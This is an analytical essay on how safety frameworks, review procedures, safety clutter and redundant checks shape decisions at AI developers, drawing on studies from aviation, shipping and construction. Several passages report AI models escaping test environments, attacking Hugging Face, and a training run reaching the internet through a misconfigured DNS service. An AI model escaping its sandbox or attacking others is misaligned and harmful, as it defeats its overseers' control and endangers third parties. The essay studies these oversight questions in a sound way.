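# How bureaucratic procedure and zero-error tolerance affect safety decisions at AI developers

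## Safety decisions at AI developers and what counts as bureaucracy

AI developers decide whether to train, test, release or halt a model under written policies called safety frameworks. These frameworks require particular tests, safeguards and decisions depending on what the model can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve developers had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. One example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as filtering harmful requests or tightly protecting the model's weights, the numbers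 a thief would need to run a copy.

Frameworks work through procedures, which are prescribed steps, such as tests, forms, reviews or approvals, that must come before or after an action. Studies of spaceflight, aviation, industry and medicine suggest that procedures can delay or distort the decisions they are meant to improve, especially where an organisation also aims for zero risk or treats every mistake as unacceptable. Whether this happens at AI developers is harder to establish, because nearly everything outsiders know about their decisions comes from the developers themselves.

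### One model at the gates

The most important safety decisions at an AI developer are whether to start a training run, whether to run a test that is itself risky, whether to let staff use the model for real work, whether to release it, and whether to halt any of this after a warning. Several of these decisions arose for an OpenAI model called Astra in August 2026.

The month before, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra then did well enough in OpenAI's own tests that the company said it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each area of risk: High, which requires safeguards to be in place before release, and Critical,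 which also requires them during development. For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that the model, with tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

OpenAI's written rule for a Critical model is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. What OpenAI did was narrower. It paused the Astra work that failed its new security requirements but allowed Astra training that met them to continue. It also imposed a two-week stop on reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns reward for success) for its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*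 (2026).

Even this blunt rule left OpenAI plenty of room for judgment, and two careful readers could disagree about whether the company followed it. OpenAI called its finding preliminary and had not classified Astra as Critical. Yet in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy California and EU law, the company says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. And if the new security requirements amount to the missing Critical standard, the rule requires only a partial pause.

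OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the other gates more fully. A model begins in research, inside sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments with restricted access. It then moves to internal deployment, where staff use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment, where customers can use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move. Risky tests take place in the research stage, and they are risky because the model needs tools and some freedom to show what it can do. OpenAI also promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber abilities before releasing it. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

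A developer can halt work at any stage. Since August, OpenAI has aimed for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 20 September, a model in training bypassed network isolation through a misconfigured DNS service (which translates domain names into network addresses) and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post.

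### Who tests, who advises, who decides

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the roles in their safety decisions in some detail. Anthropic's current text is the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls its governance section thin. A third-party summary by ConductAtlas identifies the approver only as "an appropriate corporate governance body".

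| | Who tests | Who advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company staff, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk; outside testers for some models | Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders | The CEO or a person the CEO designates; the Board may reverse the decision |
| Anthropic | In-house subject experts, who also draft the risk report | Internal reviewers and usually trusted outsiders | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer together |
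| Google DeepMind | Company staff | Outside parties "where required or appropriate" | A corporate governance body |

Developers also differ in the safety documents they produce. Before general release, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, separately from its releases. The report states the developer's current level of risk but does not have to show that a set standard is met. OpenAI collects its test results in a Capabilities Report and its planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI still called safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI said it had introduced them.

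Under OpenAI's framework, the company's advisers cannot "filibuster" a decision. Leadership appoints them for one-year terms, can decide without them, and can ask for a fast track when a severe risk develops quickly. A review can therefore drag on only if leadership lets it, but the advisers also have little power to resist leaders who want to release a model. Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer normally inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only after approving a risk report. They need approval from both bodies when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create.

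How these arrangements work in practice is less clear. In July 2026, OpenAI split up its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* argues that no single team now has a complete view of those risks. The article also notes that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision on Astra. OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so its row in the table may become outdated.

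### Bureaucracy without the insult

In everyday speech, "bureaucracy" means pointless paperwork, so calling a procedure bureaucratic already implies that it is useless. The German sociologist Max Weber used the word neutrally in *Economy and Society* (1922) for an organisation with written rules, a fixed division of labour, a hierarchy in which higher offices supervise lower ones, and records kept in files. Weber thought this form of organisation was better than earlier ones, and he counted speed among its advantages.

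By that definition, these developers run safety bureaucracies, because they have written rules, separate testing from approval, and keep reports. The law now enforces some of these procedures. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces fines of up to one million dollars per violation. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. The EU's Code of Practice recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release.

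In his 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", the American sociologist Robert Merton explained how such a system can defeat itself. An organisation needs its officials to behave predictably, so it presses them to follow the rules strictly and ties their careers to doing so. The officials come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them to cases the rule-makers never foresaw, where following a rule frustrates its purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals. One of his examples was the case of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted Balchen's five years of continuous residence.

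The closest thing to a documented case at an AI developer comes from Anthropic. Its first policy required a round of testing every three months, and Anthropic later reported that this schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. This fits Merton's account well, but what happened next fits it poorly. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that it finished one round three days late while its teams improved the tests, and it then lengthened the interval to six months. The staff bent the rule to serve its purpose, and the company changed the rule about a year after adopting it. However, a longer interval also suits a company that wants to move quickly, and the only source for these events is Anthropic itself.

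Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year to check whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its current policy, which limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A developer could complete every step, misjudge the danger, and still pass such a review. Sociologists call it decoupling when actual practice differs from formal policy, or when people carry out the practice faithfully but it fails to produce the intended result. No published evidence shows that this has happened at Anthropic.

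### Many steps, no risk, no mistakes

Complaints about safety bureaucracy often run together three things that a developer can have separately.

The simplest sense of "bureaucracy" is a large number of procedures. Some of them may be safety clutter, meaning safety activity that persists although it does not make the work safer, but a process can also have many steps that are all useful.

A risk-elimination goal is a target of no risk or very low risk, set regardless of what is achievable. A company could adopt one without adding any bureaucratic procedure. OpenAI's written procedures have many steps but no such goal, and they give leadership an explicit role in "accepting any residual risks". Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy was mostly about what level of risk the company could promise to reach.

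Zero-error tolerance means treating any error or incident as unacceptable, however small it is and whatever avoiding it would require. A manager practises it by sacking whoever was on duty when something went wrong, even if the firm has few rules and readily takes risks. The published frameworks contain little about how developers treat staff who make mistakes. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy from retaliation, but this promise leaves open what happens to the person responsible for the breach.

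These problems need different remedies. Requiring fewer approvals does not stop engineers from hiding their errors, and an unreachable target stays unreachable even if the company forgives errors.

### Slow and distorted decisions

A safety decision is slow, as the term is used here, if it comes too late for the hazard. The useful measure is decision latency, the time from the first recorded warning to a decision that changes the hazard. A two-week review is fast enough for a danger that takes months to build. OpenAI's two half-hour limits add up to about an hour between a concern surfacing and a pause, and an automated agent can do a great deal in that time. OpenAI says it can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, so almost all of the hour is spent noticing the problem and judging it.

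OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases", and Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. If the hazard is real, the framework is meant to delay releases. However, OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment research into the newly secured environments, which suggests that the pause had also held up some of that research. Such delays can harm safety as well as revenue.

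A decision is distorted when it differs from the one the evidence supports. A company can miss a hazard by judging a dangerous system safe, or raise a false alarm by judging a safe system dangerous. Deciding quickly does not prevent distortion. Some false alarms are not signs of distortion. OpenAI's rule to pause when in doubt will produce some unnecessary pauses, which the company presumably accepts in order to miss fewer real attacks.

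### The commercial explanation

Commercial pressure can produce both effects without any bureaucracy. A developer close to a launch has reasons to put off a test, to read an ambiguous result as reassuring, and to conclude that a warning needs more study. If this happens often enough, it becomes the normalization of deviance, in which people come to see a departure from a safety norm as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. Anthropic acknowledges the conflict, writing that its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

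The direction of a developer's errors offers a rough way to tell commercial pressure from cumbersome procedure. Commercial pressure should favour release, leading to late halts, prompt launches and missed hazards. Cumbersome procedure should delay both halts and launches, and should produce false alarms as well as missed hazards. The test is imperfect because a company may also add paperwork for commercial reasons, either to satisfy a regulator or to have evidence to show in court. The public record of the August pause counts against the simplest commercial explanation. According to Help Net Security, the tighter security caused significant costs and delays to research, and the wider monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. But the pause also followed an attack on another company, when continuing as before would have been expensive too.

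### What there is to go on

Developers' own accounts are the only regular source on how these companies make decisions, and the companies choose what goes into them. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it listed four shortfalls and judged that all of them posed minimal risk, a judgment nobody outside the company could check. Incident reports contain more dates and detail, but companies write them after something has gone wrong, so they rarely cover a needless halt or a warning that a committee handled well.

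Outside bodies also compare and score the frameworks, but they assess only the text, not how developers act. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. These counts include an Anthropic policy that the company has since replaced. Researchers have observed procedures over decades, with accident records to compare them against, only in other industries. Those industries mostly used technology that changed slowly, under regulators with long experience of it, so any conclusion about AI developers drawn from them is an inference.

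## How safety procedures accumulate and become paperwork

Organizations usually add safety procedures one at a time, mostly for decent reasons, and rarely remove them. In *What is safety clutter, really?*, Lingard credits the safety researcher Drew Rae and his colleagues with coining the term "safety clutter" in 2018 for what builds up. A procedure counts as clutter if it doesn't improve safety, as with a popular training day that changes nothing. A form that catches mistakes is not clutter, even if people hate filling it in.

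In *How to reduce safety clutter*, an interview on the vendor podcast Safety Labs by Slice, Rae described how he, Provan, Weber and Dekker reached the conclusions in their 2018 paper. Researchers had spent weeks or months at workplaces for other projects, none specifically about clutter, watching ordinary work and sitting in on managers' meetings. They pooled what they had seen, then put their tentative conclusions to safety practitioners to find out which ones people would dispute. This is a good way to learn how clutter forms, but a poor way to learn how common it is or how much damage it does. Rae concedes that damage is probably where "we've got least evidence".

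### How a step gets in and stays

Accident investigators look idle if they end a report without recommendations, so they make some, and these nearly always call for doing something more. The report then goes to a manager, who also wants to contribute and adds a point, and perhaps to that manager's boss, who does the same. Rae could think of one famous exception, the inquiry into the 1988 rail crash at Clapham Junction in London, which counted the build-up of railway rules among the causes.

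Companies also tend to apply the new step too widely. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that corrective actions after serious events on building sites often became blanket requirements, which burdened crews whose work did not involve the risk. Audits also tend to add procedures, because auditors look for what is missing. Rae remarks that no auditor tells a firm it has too many checks and must remove some before the audit can close. A new law can also lead a company to write a second procedure on a subject it already covers, in order to match the law's wording.

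Once the step is in place, nobody is responsible for removing it. The investigator has moved on to the next accident, and the people who carry out the step have no authority over it. Even people with authority hesitate to remove it. A general manager for safety complained to Rae about "take 5s", short risk checks that workers complete before starting a task. The manager could have introduced the checks on a whim, with no evidence that they worked and no objection from anyone, but to drop them he needed the board's approval and evidence that they did not work.

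Fear of blame explains much of this imbalance. A manager who keeps a useless form wastes a few minutes of everyone's day, and nobody asks why. But if the manager drops the form and someone then gets hurt, the decision will look terrible whether or not the form would have helped, so a sensible manager keeps it. Even good evidence may not change this. Rae says that companies that supported trials showing that a safety activity did not work still use it.

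Rae doubts managers' frequent claim that they keep the paperwork for legal reasons. He thinks a file of completed forms rarely prevents a prosecution, and that evidence a firm filled them in to protect itself would do it real harm in court. In his view, "legal reasons" is a respectable way of saying that people fear criticism, as when someone makes a decision and writes the risk assessment afterwards. He also says that many companies have told him a regulator wanted some document when the regulator had told him it did not. These are one researcher's recollections, and a company's lawyers might give a different account.

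### Copies, blanket rules and surplus detail

Rae and his colleagues named three ways in which safety work turns into clutter: duplication, generalisation and over-specification. In the worst case of duplication they found, a subcontractor's worker had to sit through five safety inductions before reaching a site. The client had a general induction and one for the project, the contractor had the same pair, and the site had its own. The client and the contractor each faced audits and had to prove that the worker had received an induction. The people running the project found the general inductions not specific enough but could not drop them.

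Generalisation means applying a rule where the risk it addresses is absent. One company required hazard training for everybody on a dangerous site, including the cleaners, who never left the office. Exempting them would have made the rule longer and might have required a risk assessment to prove they stayed indoors. Rae also heard of a manager who had to tick off ten "golden rules" at every site, including one on work at height. At one site nobody was working at height, so he asked someone to put up a ladder.

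A procedure becomes over-specified when a company adds a line to it after each mishap. Eventually it describes one version of the job in such detail that it fits no other version. For example, if a vehicle check includes the fuel cap, the driver of an electric vehicle must either do something absurd or sign a false statement. Small false statements like this matter because people who sign them learn to treat signing the form and doing the check as separate activities.

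All of these could plausibly happen at an AI developer. To give hypothetical examples, separate teams might ask a model's owners the same questions for a security review and a release review, a team building a speech transcriber might receive a biological-risk questionnaire, and a checklist might still include a test that every recent model passes. Nobody appears to have published a count of safety clutter inside an AI developer, or even a rough list of the steps a model goes through and the problems each step has caught.

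*Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, classifies clutter in construction into 11 types, based on three focus groups with experienced practitioners and observation at 11 building sites. Its main distinction is between "pure" and "conditional" clutter. Pure clutter has little value however well people do it. AIHS gives the example of judging a firm's risk of serious injury by its total count of recordable injuries, which is a poor guide to that risk. Conditional clutter is a useful activity that someone has designed or delivered badly, such as a sound briefing given to the wrong crew. Most of the types are conditional, so the remedy will often be to repair a step, and a company that deletes whatever its staff complain about may also remove some protection.

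Most of the evidence that safety procedures become clutter comes from staff complaints. In *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value*, Halligan, Janes and Conner (2023) surveyed healthcare staff in the United Kingdom and Australia. The practices that staff often named as low value included paperwork, duplication and "intentional rounding", in which nurses visit patients at set intervals. Staff can tell which procedures waste their time more easily than which ones have prevented accidents. Raheemy and colleagues think clutter distracts from the controls that prevent deaths, but they accept that a direct causal link to serious injuries needs more evidence.

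### Pressure from outside the firm

Fear of blame and the urge to make recommendations are not new, so they cannot fully explain why safety paperwork has grown so much. Dekker (2014), in *The bureaucratization of safety*, dates the acceleration to the 1970s and attributes it to regulation, liability and insurance, the spread of outsourcing and contracting, and technology that made it easier to monitor people and store records. Clients who no longer employ the workers want proof that someone else is looking after them, and companies that can easily store every record have little reason to consider which ones are worth keeping.

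Dekker credits these changes with real benefits, including less harm, more consistent practice and greater transparency, but argues that they also have effects that undermine their purpose. Each new safety initiative yields less than the one before. Managers play "numbers games" with the statistics used to judge them. Organisations get worse at anticipating events that their categories do not cover, and the division of labour hides information from the people who need it, which sociologists call structural secrecy. An AI developer should worry most about the unexpected events, because its models keep gaining abilities that no existing form covers.

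Dekker's later paper *Safety after neoliberalism* argues that governments that cut their own rules mostly moved the rule-making elsewhere. It cites a 2014 estimate that in one Western country about 60% of rules came from industry and 40% from government. The estimate counts all rules equally, but it casts doubt on the obvious remedy of less regulation.

### Fish farms and cargo ships

*How deregulation can become overregulation*, by Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues, is the most direct study of this shift. It examines why fish farming and cargo shipping companies in Norway build such large safety systems when the regulations behind them are quite simple. Both industries work under functional regulation, in which the state sets a goal, the company designs its own system to meet it, and inspectors verify that the system exists and works. Norwegian fish farms have had to run such systems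 since 1996, and cargo ships since 1999, when Norway began enforcing the international ISM Code.

In 2017, the researchers interviewed 35 people at seven salmon-farming companies and 10 navigators from six shipping companies. Most of the fish farmers worked at the cages, and eight were managers or office staff. The interviews lasted one to two hours and included direct questions about why procedures existed.

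Interviewees gave three reasons for the growth in procedures. First, practical work is hard to verify from an office, so companies required written records of it. One chief officer said his ship threw away its simple sheets and received 23 binders. Second, managers feared having too few procedures. A fish farm's operational manager explained that if something went wrong during a task with no written procedure, "one gets hung". Third, companies wanted systems that auditors would recognise and approve. Shipping firms, which run on thin margins, bought ready-made systems that consultants had written for larger, more complex vessels. Their crews carried on working as before.

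Audits then led to more procedures and more preparation for audits. When an auditor records a fault, the company must "close" it, and adding a procedure is an easy way to do so. An auditor faulted one officer's ship for not planning each voyage separately, although every voyage was the same. Crews learned the auditors' personal interests and prepared for them. For example, one auditor, a former factory manager who had lived through a large chemical accident, concentrated on chemicals, while another might walk past a crane in terrible condition. Some seafarers eventually came to value their company's internal audits as preparation for the official ones.

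The researchers acknowledge that for this paper they kept only what people said about excessive rules and left out the favourable stories, so it cannot show how often the systems helped. Some favourable remarks remain. A fish farmer said that his firm's rules were stricter than the government's and "for the best for the people", and a chief officer recalled an auditor who saw everything that he and his colleague had become blind to. The researchers also had no comparison group under detailed state rules and no accident figures of their own. They give a plausible account of how light regulation leads to heavy paperwork, but they do not show that heavier regulation would have produced less. They suggest a sort of homeostasis, in which firms end up with about as many rules under either approach.

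### Whether AI developers are in the same position

The resemblance in legal design is close. California's SB 53 is functional regulation, since it requires large developers to publish a framework covering listed topics, leaves most of the content to them, and makes their commitments binding. The companies had also started writing their own rules before any law required them to.

The need for verifiable records probably affects AI developers much as it affected the fish farms. An outsider can confirm that a company ran a test on time and that the right person signed the report, but can hardly confirm that the staff interpreted an ambiguous result sensibly. The annual outside review that Anthropic commissions covers only procedural compliance, which is a natural result of this difficulty.

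Fear of liability may affect AI developers differently from the Norwegian managers, who feared punishment for having too few procedures. A Californian developer risks a fine for breaching the framework it wrote itself, so its lawyers may advise it to promise less and in vaguer terms. Procedures could then accumulate in internal checklists that outsiders never see, even as the published framework gets shorter. Measuring clutter by the length of public frameworks would miss this growth.

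The EU comes closer to giving developers a ready-made set of procedures, because they can comply with its AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Kodama and Chen note that a company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must demonstrate compliance some other way. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests comparing the company's measures with the Code's, and warns that such a company may receive more requests for information. This gives companies a reason to use the Code's methods even when their own are better.

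The leading AI developers have two advantages over a small shipping company that bought its safety system because it could not afford to write one. They employ the people who invented the tests, and they revise their frameworks often. Anthropic, for example, has already relaxed a testing schedule that was taking time from better work. It would therefore be unfair to infer from the design of a law that developers will end up with 23 binders of procedures.

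### When the document replaces the work

Unnecessary forms waste time, but a worse problem arises when people treat a form as evidence that somebody has dealt with the hazard. Størkersen (2018) opens her doctoral thesis by quoting a ship's captain who asked, "We've got the papers in order, but is it really better?" He pointed out that ships were running aground as often as before.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic explanation of decoupling in 1977. Organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect them, and a hospital or school without the expected departments and policies looks illegitimate. If the expected structure suits the work badly, the organisation keeps it for display and lets staff work in whatever way gets the job done. The Norwegian crews with their unread binders are an example.

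Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in 2012 that pressure from auditors was making it more common for staff to follow a policy faithfully and still miss its goal. This kind of decoupling is much harder to detect than staff not following the policy, because an inspector who compares the policy with the practice will find that they match.

Safety documents are especially likely to become paperwork when they concern events that nobody has experienced. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for cleaning up enormous oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a reactor accident, and moving city populations before a nuclear war. He called these plans fantasy documents. The planners had almost no relevant experience, so they borrowed from events that looked similar, for example by treating a huge spill as a small one that needed more equipment. The plans could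 not have worked as written, but they persuaded the public, and often the planners, that the danger was under control.

AI developers write about catastrophes that have never happened, which is the situation Clarke studied. But they can test a model's dangerous abilities and try to break its safeguards beforehand, whereas no one could rehearse the evacuation of Long Island. His criticism therefore applies less to the parts of a framework that rest on such tests than to the parts that describe what the company would do after, say, losing control of a model.

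A safety document can miss a physical hazard even in an old machine. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the design flaw behind the fire had been present for decades. He found that the best opportunity to find it had been the aircraft's safety case, the document meant to show that it was safe to fly.

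BAE Systems had prepared that safety case for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the fire. According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about thirty years, so they treated the case as a paper exercise to document that belief. They left many of the hazards open or unclassified and misjudged the one that led to the fire. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without checking it properly, and each organisation could say that another was responsible for reviewing it.

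Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people who operate the aircraft write them. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", because a team that sets out to write a safety case already knows what it has to conclude. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes the general pattern, in which an activity makes people confident that a system is safe although it had no real chance of revealing that the system was unsafe. One way to check a safety review for this problem is to ask what result would have stopped the project.

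Audits should catch failures like this, but they are vulnerable to the same problem. In *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae classified the corrective actions that followed safety audits by what each would change. Most concerned documents and administrative systems, and few changed a hazard directly. This is partly because auditors who inspect administrative systems will find faults in those systems. Still, the results suggest that a company could address every audit finding without changing its most dangerous work.

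### What a large developer owes, and to whom

Until recently, AI developers could decide how much safety paperwork to produce. The table lists the main legal duties as Kodama and Chen describe them. California's stricter requirements apply to developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model and earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

| | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) |
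|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published on the developer's website; binding | Must include a security goal naming the attackers it will keep out | Like California's, in more detail |
| Risk assessment | Summary of the risks from internal use of models, normally every three months | Evaluation of new models, usually with independent outsiders as well as staff | Broadly like California's |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Within 72 hours |
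| Staff concerns | Anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported | Channels for concerns; yearly notice of the whistleblower policy | Broadly like California's |
| Records | | Kept for at least five years | |

California law also calls for a public transparency report with each new frontier model, and the European Code calls for a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. Illinois' SB 315 covers the same subject.

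California and the EU both want developers to assess chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. The EU's list also includes harmful manipulation, and California's includes models that commit crimes such as extortion on their own. A developer can therefore reuse most of an assessment, but must adapt it to cover these differences.

The overlap is most awkward after an incident. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and somebody gets hurt as a result. The developer should report the breach to the AI Office within five days and send updates every four weeks until it is resolved. It should also tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. From January, New York will require a report within 72 hours. The staff who understand the theft best will probably be writing the first reports while they are still trying to contain it.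 Each government has a fair claim to know, and similarity alone doesn't make the reports redundant, but a single report on the shortest deadline would serve nearly the same purpose.

OpenAI's documents are a small example of a company both avoiding and creating duplicate paperwork. OpenAI wrote one companion framework for California and the EU instead of two, but it also kept its older Preparedness Framework. Anyone asking in August 2026 whether OpenAI should treat Astra as "Critical" therefore had to read both frameworks. The duplication had consequences for a real decision, though nothing public shows that it confused anyone inside the company.

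### Rituals, or a way of finding things out

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), whose four authors include one from Google Research, accuses the AI safety field of "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", meaning that it audits and documents models without asking how these activities lead to safe outcomes. The paper draws on accidents such as Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to argue that safety depends on the whole organisation around a technology. A document can therefore do very little for safety unless people use it to work through design choices, deployment decisions and incidents.

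They also argue that paperwork can make matters worse. A large amount of irrelevant or incorrect documentation may be worse than none, because the important fact is somewhere inside it and everyone assumes that someone else has read it. Disclosure can also hide how much discretion managers still have. And a company can avoid real change by producing only the minimum that a rule requires, as American employers did with their sexual harassment procedures.

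It is uncertain how much of this applies to the leading AI developers. Kroll and colleagues did not observe how any of these companies uses its safety documents, and most of their evidence comes from other industries. They say that the value of documentation is an empirical question that needs study. An "unvalidated" practice is one that nobody has checked, so it may still work.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. These written arguments would come much earlier than the one Google DeepMind requires before release. The earlier timing is right if a model can cause harm during training, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

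This is also where a safety case is most likely to go wrong as the Nimrod's did. A paused training run leaves expensive computers idle, so everyone involved wants the document finished and knows what conclusion is expected. The model's abilities also change during training, so a case may describe a weaker system than the one running a month later. Unlike the Nimrod's engineers, the people writing the case have no thirty-year record to consult. That record misled the engineers, but people without one are more likely to resort to the guesswork that Clarke described.

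The best reply is that writing a safety case is useful even if nobody reads it. Knowledge about a dangerous model is scattered across teams. One knows which tests the model passed, another how the test environment connects to the internet, and a third which alerts the monitoring system has been missing. Somebody who has to argue in writing that a run is safe must ask all of them, and will notice when two answers conflict. This may matter more at OpenAI now that it has split up its Preparedness team. Kroll and colleagues accept the general point that preparing documents can help people perceive risks and communicate about them.

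This reply seems right to me in principle, and the Nimrod review supports it, since Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have been the chance to find the flaw. But the reply justifies only safety cases whose writers investigate as they write. A consultant who assembles one from older documents, or a team that has a language model draft it from a template, produces the document without investigating. Anthropic's report on its stronger safeguards shows that a developer can publish a long argument, but readers can't tell from a finished argument what its writers learned while producing it.

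Independent challenge helps only if the critic has access to the facts, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Kroll and colleagues recommend assigning particular people to argue against the case, but they cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not genuine or the others saw it as a formality. QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case shows that calling an adviser independent does not ensure effective challenge.

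A developer could learn a lot about how its safety documents are used from access records it probably already has. When Rae's group checked who opened companies' electronic safety manuals, they found it was mostly the safety department preparing for audits.

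## What an extra check adds, and what it costs in time

A useful check may still not be worth adding. Earlier checks may already catch most of the errors it could catch, or work may pile up while people wait for a reviewer. Both problems can occur even when staff are diligent and every form serves a purpose, as simple numerical examples show.

### Four reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose n reviewers check a system for defects before release, and each has a probability q of catching any given defect. If they work independently, a defect gets past all of them with probability (1−q)^n. When q is 0.6, one reviewer lets through 40% of defects, two let through 16%, three 6.4% and four 2.6%.

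Reviewers are independent if one missing a defect doesn't change the chance that the next will miss it. Reviewers who read the same test results, or learned the job from the same person, are not independent. So suppose instead that every check of this kind misses the same 10% of defects, and that the formula applies only to the rest.

| Number of checks | Share that slips through, all defects visible | Share that slips through, 10% invisible |
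|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 46% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 16% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 12% |

The fourth check now removes about three and a half percentage points, and no number of further checks can bring the share of defects remaining below 10%. The company's review records would look the same with or without the blind spot, because each reviewer would still find 40% as many defects as the one before. A manager who extrapolated from those records would expect about 3% of defects to remain after four checks, when the true figure was 12%. The defects that every reviewer misses come to light only when something goes wrong or somebody looks in a different way.

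Adding a different kind of check helps a lot. Suppose two of the original reviewers are joined by a check that catches 60% of defects of every kind, including those the reviewers cannot see. Together they miss just under 10% of defects, which is less than even an unlimited number of the original reviewers would miss.

The 10% figure is realistic, at least for machinery. In the NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) writes that failures in which one event disables several units typically make up a tenth of all failures. He concludes that adding more than two or three identical units usually gains little, and recommends units that use different technologies and come from different makers. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for reviewers at an AI developer, who may share a test suite, a manager and a launch date. Three teams that all rely on the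 same automated test results are probably closer to one check than to three.

### More guards, less security

The formula also assumes that people work just as hard when others are checking too. The political scientist Scott Sagan disputed that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written after the September 2001 attacks prompted a rush to add guards at American nuclear sites. A spare pump works the same whether or not another is beside it, but guards know about each other, and each may work less hard in the belief that the others will make up for it. Sagan calls this social shirking.

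Suppose two reviewers who would each catch 60% of defects alone each catch only 35% when they work as a pair. Together they miss 42%, slightly more than the 40% one reviewer working alone would miss, and they take twice the reviewing time. But a second reviewer still helps as long as each catches more than about 37%, so their catch rates can fall a good deal before the pair does no better than one reviewer.

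Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, raised a similar objection to Sagan's own illustration. Sagan supposed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone. Bunn tried taking off 15%, and then 5%, of whatever effectiveness the guards had left. Working through the three assumptions gives these chances that at least one guard does the job:

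| Guards | Each extra guard costs the others 15 points | 15% of what is left | 5% of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The right number of guards could be two, five, or as many as a plant can afford, depending on a quantity for which Bunn found no public data. He also thought a larger force might be more willing to fight, since some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. Similarly, a safety reviewer who expects to be overruled may be more willing to object alongside other reviewers, though this is a guess.

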